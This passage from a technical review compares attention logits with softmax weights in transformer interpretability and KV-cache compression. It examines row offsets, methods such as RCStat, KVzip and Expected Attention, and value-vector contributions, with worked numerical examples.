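A more informative comparison in the table is between the two versions of RCStat. The within-row version compares a query's prompt logits only with the same query's logits on tokens in the stand-in window. Any row offset cancels, so this version would give the same results on log weights, apart from rounding. It achieved between half and four fifths of the pooled version's improvement over TOVA, depending on the model and the compression, so at least that much of the improvement doesn't require logits.

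The pooled version compares prompt logits from one row with baseline logits from every row, so offsets do affect it. Suppose two generated tokens each have a logit of 1 with a single prompt token and logits of 2 with themselves and each other, so every Z is zero. Adding 4 to every logit in the second token's row leaves its attention weights unchanged, but the prompt logits become 1 and 5 and the baseline logits become 2, 6 and 6. One of the six pairs, 5 and 2, now gives a Z of 3, so the score rises from 0 to 0.5.

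An arbitrary offset should add noise, yet the pooled version did better in all six comparisons. Mahapatra and colleagues attribute this to dropping the assumption that the generated tokens are independent of each other. There are at least four more specific explanations, which they don't separate:

- Offsets may be informative. In the pooled version, a row with a high offset counts for more, because nearly all its prompt logits exceed the baseline, while a row with a low offset counts for almost nothing. If queries with high offsets are better guides to future queries, this weighting helps.
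- Pooling gives a steadier baseline. With a window of eight tokens, the within-row version compares the first token's prompt logits with a single number, its logit with itself, and the last token's with eight numbers. The pooled version always uses all 36.
- Pooling may produce fewer ties. In the within-row version, every prompt token below the baseline scores zero for that query, however far below it is. A high offset lifts a whole row above much of the pooled baseline, so the order of its weaker tokens still counts. A random offset could have the same benefit.
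- The two versions may divide the cache among heads differently, even when they drop the same total.

Two changes to the pooled version would largely decide between these. The first is to subtract each row's mean logit before pooling, which keeps the larger baseline but removes the raw offset. If the smaller model's error stayed near 0.157, the offsets would be unnecessary, and if it rose to about 0.196, they would matter. The second is to keep the offsets but shuffle them among the queries. If shuffled offsets worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would come from the spread of offsets and not from any information they contain about the queries. Both tests should fix the number of tokens each head keeps.

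### Other tests in cache compression

Two other systems compared logits with weights for similar purposes, and each happens to isolate one of the two changes that RCStat's control combines.

*KVzip* prompts the model to repeat the text, scores each cache entry by the largest attention weight it receives during the repetition, and keeps the highest-scoring entries in each layer. Log weights would select the same entries, so a variant that uses raw logits differs only in omitting the log-normaliser. This variant saves computation, but its compression ratio was about 10 per cent worse on a retrieval task with Llama 3.1-8B. The row offsets did harm here, presumably because a query with a high offset can give many entries a high maximum even if they attract little attention.

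*Vegas* (Yue, Xue and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts several tokens while attending to a small part of its cache, then checks the draft with full attention. The system selects that part by averaging logits over the draft tokens and heads. For each draft token and head, logits differ from log weights by an offset that is the same for every candidate token in the cache, so averaging log weights would select the same tokens. Comparing averaged logits with averaged weights therefore tests only the effect of taking the logarithm. Yue and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurately the model drafted. They suggest that the heads' logits vary by similar amounts, so no single head dominates the average, and that many heads favour the same tokens. They prefer logits because fast attention kernels already compute them, while the weights need an extra step.

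Neither result rules out the gains Mahapatra and colleagues report, because neither system has to rank heads by how much they use the prompt. But the results make lost information a less likely explanation for those gains. When the offset was the only difference, including it made compression worse.

In *QUOKA*, a third system, Jones, Park and colleagues (2026) select keys for a whole block of queries at once. They argue that raw dot products are unstable when combined across queries, so they use cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of queries and keys. On the RULER benchmark of long-text tasks, this improved the selection by more than 10 per cent, even though differences in key length affect the real attention. The improvement suggests that logit scale did more harm than good in that setting.

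Some recent compression methods use logarithms of weights. *KVzap* (2026) trains a small model to predict the logarithm of a weight-based score, to match the exponential in the softmax. Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, start from the identity between row-centred logits and centred log weights. For a single future query, this identity means that one direction in key space ranks all cached tokens exactly. They then average the attention weights over up to 128 future queries, take the logarithm, and fit one direction to predict the result. Averaging before taking the logarithm combines rows with different denominators, so the single direction is only an approximation. Across four models, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the attention tokens later received. They don't compare this target with plain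 weights or raw logits, so their results don't supply the missing control either.

Their results also show that TOVA is no longer hard to beat. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, Qwen3-8B scored 33.40 per cent with its full cache. With 70 per cent of the cache removed, it scored 30.22 with TOVA and 32.41 with the method of Shijo and Yoshihama, which also uses the value vectors. *EchoPress* (2026) describes methods that make the model repeat its text, such as KVzip, as the state of the art in compression quality. However, compressing a text with KVzip takes more than twice as long as initially processing it. KVzip scores tokens by their attention weights, so using weights does not by itself prevent strong compression.

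Mahapatra and colleagues released RCStat in June 2025 and later submitted a revised version to ICLR 2026, which rejected it. In the revised abstract, they report improvements in attribution accuracy of 2 to 16 per cent, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the original. They still attribute the advantage of logits to information that the softmax suppresses. No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment.

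## Other task comparisons, and the value vectors that both scores omit

Researchers have also tried using logits and weights to explain text classifiers, answer multiple-choice questions and design a new attention layer. The results are mixed, and some of the differences come from row offsets or position encoding.

### Explaining text classifications

Explanations of a classifier's decision often give positive scores to words that supported the decision and negative scores to words that counted against it. Attention weights can't be negative, so Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, also tried using the logits from before the softmax. They fine-tuned the older language models BERT and DistilBERT, the smaller of the two, on seven datasets that included hate speech, medical notes and film reviews.

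There are many ways to turn a model's attention into one score per token. An analyst can average or multiply over heads and layers, or pick a single head or layer, and then read off a row or column of the resulting table. For BERT, Mylonas and colleagues' options make 784 combinations. Their method tries all of them on each text and keeps the one that does best on a test of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (1/n) Σ v(i) / r(i)

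The test replaces each of the n tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The value v(i) is the resulting fall in the predicted probability if the token's score was positive, or the rise if the score was negative. The rank r(i) orders the tokens by the absolute value of their scores, so those with the largest absolute scores count most.

Mylonas and colleagues ran this search separately on weights and on logits, so it did not select between the two for each text. They scored three of the datasets both by token and by sentence, which makes 20 comparisons over the two models. The best results from each were nearly tied, with logits giving the most faithful explanations in 9 comparisons and weights in 11. Logits did better in 5 of the 6 comparisons by sentence but only 4 of the 14 by token.

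Without the search, logits did much worse. The usual method averages scores over all heads and layers and takes the row of the classification token, a special token at the start of the text. With logits, this method ranked last of ten on almost every dataset. Mylonas and colleagues found that many of its explanations contained only negative scores.

Row offsets can cause this failure. Suppose a text has three tokens, and replacing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If their logits are 3, 1 and 0.5, the explanation's score is (0.4/1 + 0.1/2 + 0/3)/3, or 0.15. Subtracting 4 from every logit in the row gives −1, −3 and −3.5. All the signs are now negative, the order by absolute size is reversed, and the score falls to −0.06. BERT's key biases can shift rows this way without affecting its attention weights. Centring each row would at least have given signs that don't depend on the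 offset.

A second measure compares the explanations with the words or sentences that human annotators marked as reasons. It uses only the order of the scores, so the offset doesn't affect it. With the usual recipe, averaging logits over heads and layers puts a row's tokens in the same order as averaging log weights, so the measure tests only the effect of the logarithm. Five datasets have such annotations, and across the two models, logits did better in five of the ten comparisons and weights in the other five.

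### Picking an answer from a list

Some heads attend from the end of a multiple-choice question to the correct option. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, used these heads to answer the questions. They took the dot product of the last token's query with the key of the line break after each option, and chose the option with the highest value. They used 5 per cent of the questions to pick the head and the rest to test it. Across the 24 models tested, a single head in a model beat that model's own answers by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completions, and by up to 49.8 on a dialogue dataset.

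Tulchinskii and colleagues compared this score with the attention weight on the same tokens. All the options are in one row, so the softmax can't change which of them comes first, and ordinary logits would have given the same answers as the weights. But they compute the dot product for their score before the rotary encoding, so it leaves out the effect of distance, which differs from option to option. Any gap between the two scores must come from the rotation, and they describe removing it as critical to some of their results. An analyst who wants to know how well two tokens match regardless of distance therefore needs the unrotated queries and keys.

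Tulchinskii and colleagues' results also show that a head can pick out the correct option even when the model answers incorrectly. They suggest that later layers tend to override the information in these heads.

### Averaging before or after the softmax

The largest reported advantage for logits comes from a new attention layer. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) designed the layer to reduce the attention that models give to punctuation and special tokens, which the paper treats as partly noise. Each head computes several sets of logits, or "signals", from shorter queries and keys, averages the signals, and then applies one softmax. The alternative is to apply a softmax to each signal and average the resulting weights.

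They give two arguments for averaging the logits. One is that averaging S logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of their exponentials:

exp((z₁ + … + z_S)/S) = (exp z₁ · … · exp z_S)^(1/S)

A geometric mean is less sensitive to a few very large values than an arithmetic mean. The other argument is that averaging after the softmax makes attention too flat. Suppose a token's logit is 6 higher than its only competitor's in one signal and 2 lower in another. Averaging before the softmax gives a difference of 2, and so a weight of 0.88. Averaging after the softmax combines weights of 0.998 and 0.119 into only 0.56.

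The argument about outliers is weaker than it looks, because softmax normalizes the exponentials and no signal can contribute a weight above 1. Suppose seven of eight signals give two tokens equal logits and the eighth gives the first token a lead of 24. Averaging the logits gives the first token a lead of 3, which softmax converts to a weight of 0.95. Averaging the softmax outputs gives it a weight of 0.56, so in this example the outlier has much more influence on the averaged logits.

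Kobyzev and colleagues tested both versions with two signals in language models of 125 million parameters, trained on 28 billion tokens. Over eight benchmarks, averaging logits scored 40.6 per cent, averaging softmax outputs scored 35.5, and an ordinary transformer scored 39.8. They state that both versions used the new attention in every layer, but the results behind the 40.6 match, on every benchmark, those they report for a model that used it only in the upper half. The discrepancy probably matters little, since their model with the new attention in every layer scored 40.4.

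The low score suggests that the softmax version failed to train properly. It scored 25.9 per cent on HellaSwag and 27.5 per cent on an easy science test, where guessing gives about 25, and close to 50 per cent on two tests with two options. Somewhat flatter attention should lower scores far less than this.

The logit version, meanwhile, is almost an ordinary transformer. If q and k are the S short queries and the S short keys joined end to end, with total dimension d, then

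(1/S) Σ q_s · k_s / √(d/S) = (q · k / √d) / √S

The averaged logit is thus an ordinary logit divided by √S, where √S is about 1.4 for two signals and 2.8 for eight. Training can offset this factor by lengthening the queries and keys. The logits otherwise differ only in how the rotary encoding treats the shorter vectors. Kobyzev and colleagues found that their model's attention was less concentrated than an ordinary transformer's. Smaller logits would also make attention less concentrated.

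The experiment is therefore good evidence against averaging softmax outputs in a model trained from scratch, but it doesn't show that logits contain more information. Averaging log weights would have given the same attention, because the offsets of the separate signals combine into one offset, which the final softmax cancels. The choice may matter less when reading an already trained model. In their work on drafting text, Yue and colleagues found no significant difference between averaging logits and averaging weights.

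### What a token contributes to the output

Logits and weights both leave out the value vector. If W_O is the head's output matrix, the amount that token j adds to the residual stream at token i through this head is

contribution(i, j) = a(i, j) · W_O v(j)

A token can therefore have the highest logit and the highest weight in its row and still contribute almost nothing. The following example has two tokens and a residual stream with only two dimensions:

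| Token | Logit | Weight | Value vector after output matrix | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.881 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.119 | (3, 4) | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.60 |

Token A gets more than seven times as much attention as token B, but B's value vector is 50 times as long as A's, so B's contribution is nearly seven times as long as A's. A ratio of 50 is plausible, since *KVCompose* (2025), a paper on cache compression, reports that value vector lengths vary by a factor of up to about 100.

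Length can mislead too, because the effect on the model's answer depends on direction. If the direction (1, 0) raises the probability of the correct word, B adds 0.36 along it and A adds 0.09. If the direction is (0.8, −0.6) instead, with the same attention weights, B adds nothing because 3 × 0.8 and 4 × 0.6 cancel, and A adds 0.07.

On a logarithmic scale, correcting for length is a simple addition:

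log |contribution(i, j)| = s(i, j) − log-normaliser + log |W_O v(j)|

Making a token's value vector 50 times as long lengthens its contribution, relative to those of the other tokens in the row, as much as raising its logit by 3.9. In the example, this outweighs B's deficit of 2. An analyst can rank the tokens in a row by contribution length using either logits or weights, as long as the calculation includes the value term. Methods that choose heads by attention alone, such as the one Mahapatra and colleagues use, omit the value term.

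### Norms and value zeroing

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring attention by the length of the weighted value vector instead of by the weight alone. It found that frequent words with large weights in BERT tended to have short value vectors, so the weights overstated those words' influence.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested this idea alongside value zeroing, which replaces one token's value vector with zeros in every head of a layer and measures how much the layer's output changes at another token. Zeroing the vector has the same immediate effect on the heads' outputs as setting the token's weights to zero after the softmax. But value zeroing measures the change after the layer's feed-forward network, so it includes more of the computation than the length of the contribution does.

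The tests used sentences in which one word determines a grammatical choice. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, BERT has to choose "do" over "does" because of "pictures". To check whether each method identified words that mattered to the model, the paper blanked out each input token and recorded how far the probability of the correct choice fell. It then calculated the rank correlation between these falls and each method's scores, combined over all layers:

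| Method | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weights with value norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and layer normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Including the value vectors turned a slightly negative correlation into a positive one. But adding the residual connection and layer normalisation to the norm-based score lowered the correlation, so including more of the model doesn't always help. Even the best correlation is modest, perhaps partly because every method except the random scores combined its results over 12 layers with the same rough procedure.

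Cache compression methods have begun to use value vectors as well. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, estimate how strongly future queries will attend to each cached token. They treat these queries as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which gives a formula for the average exponentiated logit of a key k:

average of exp(q · k / √d) = exp(μ · k / √d + k · Σk / 2d)

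They divide the results by their sum to get estimated weights, add a small constant, and multiply by the length of each token's value vector. On 4,000-token texts from the RULER benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 with half its cache removed this way, compared with 77.6 for TOVA and 95.3 for the full cache. But with 90 per cent removed, Llama 3.1-8B scored 30.6 with this method and 37.5 with TOVA. The methods differ in several respects, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the value vectors.

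Devoto and colleagues set the small constant to 0.02 in most experiments, while the average weight in a text of 4,000 tokens is only 0.00025. For most tokens, the sum of the constant and the estimated weight is therefore close to 0.02, so their ranking depends mainly on the length of their value vectors.

The length of a value vector, like that of a query, is partly arbitrary because a change of basis can alter which value vector is longest without changing the head's output. Measuring the length after multiplying by the output matrix avoids this problem. Devoto and colleagues report that this improved their results slightly but used much more memory.

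### Scoring heads by their effect on the answer

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole heads. (The "logit" in the title is the model's output score for a word, not an attention logit.) Retrieval heads carry information from a relevant passage to the model's answer. An earlier method credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the passage and is also the word the model produces. This misses heads that attend to one thing and write another, such as a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower.

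Their score takes each token's contribution and measures how far it points toward the correct word:

φ(j) = a(j) · c(j), where c(j) = u · W_O v(j)

Here u is the direction that raises the model's output score for that word. They add up φ over the passage and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

Gema and colleagues also derive when attention alone would be enough. If c(j) has the same value c for every token, it factors out of the sum. For a passage of n tokens in a row of N, the score becomes

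c · (weight on the passage − n/(N − n) · weight on the rest)

Within one head, this equals the length-corrected attention weight on the passage times a constant c. Ranking heads by attention requires c to be the same in every head. A head with c close to zero contributes almost nothing to the answer, however strongly it attends to the passage.

They present heads that copy words verbatim as the standard case in which the condition holds. Their own analysis of copying heads contradicts this, since c(j) is high at the answer word and near zero everywhere else. Attention works well for finding such heads because they concentrate their attention on the answer word, not because the condition holds.

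To test the score, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require understanding the passage instead of matching its words. They disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query with an average query, and measured how much the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones on 800 new trials. They also tested a version of the score that uses the weights alone and is otherwise identical. With 50 heads of Qwen3-8B disabled, the results were:

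| Method for choosing the heads | Overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Earlier word-matching method, on the same kind of text | 0.337 |
| Attention weights alone | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

More than half of the improvement over the earlier method came from the new way of using attention weights, and the rest came from the value vectors. Their share could be larger, because the overlap can't fall below zero.

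Including value vectors did not help consistently across models. In three of the six models, disabling the heads ranked highest by contribution did more damage than disabling those ranked highest by weight, and in two others the results were about equal. In Gemma-3-27B, weights alone worked better. Disabling the top 20 heads by weight reduced the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by contribution. Correcting for the linear part of what later layers do narrowed the gap when many heads were disabled, but made the selection of the first few heads worse.

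Disabling heads that push toward the correct word could make that word less likely even if those heads retrieve nothing. To check for this, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that push toward the correct word mainly from outside the passage, which barely affected the answers. Disabling the top heads also barely changed the models' recall of facts from training or their arithmetic.

The contribution score still measures only a head's direct effect on the output. Later layers can amplify, cancel or transform that effect. Gema and colleagues ran two models on the text without the relevant passage, restored one head's original output at a time, and measured how far the answer recovered. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects in Qwen3-8B, and three of the ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the top ten by contribution.
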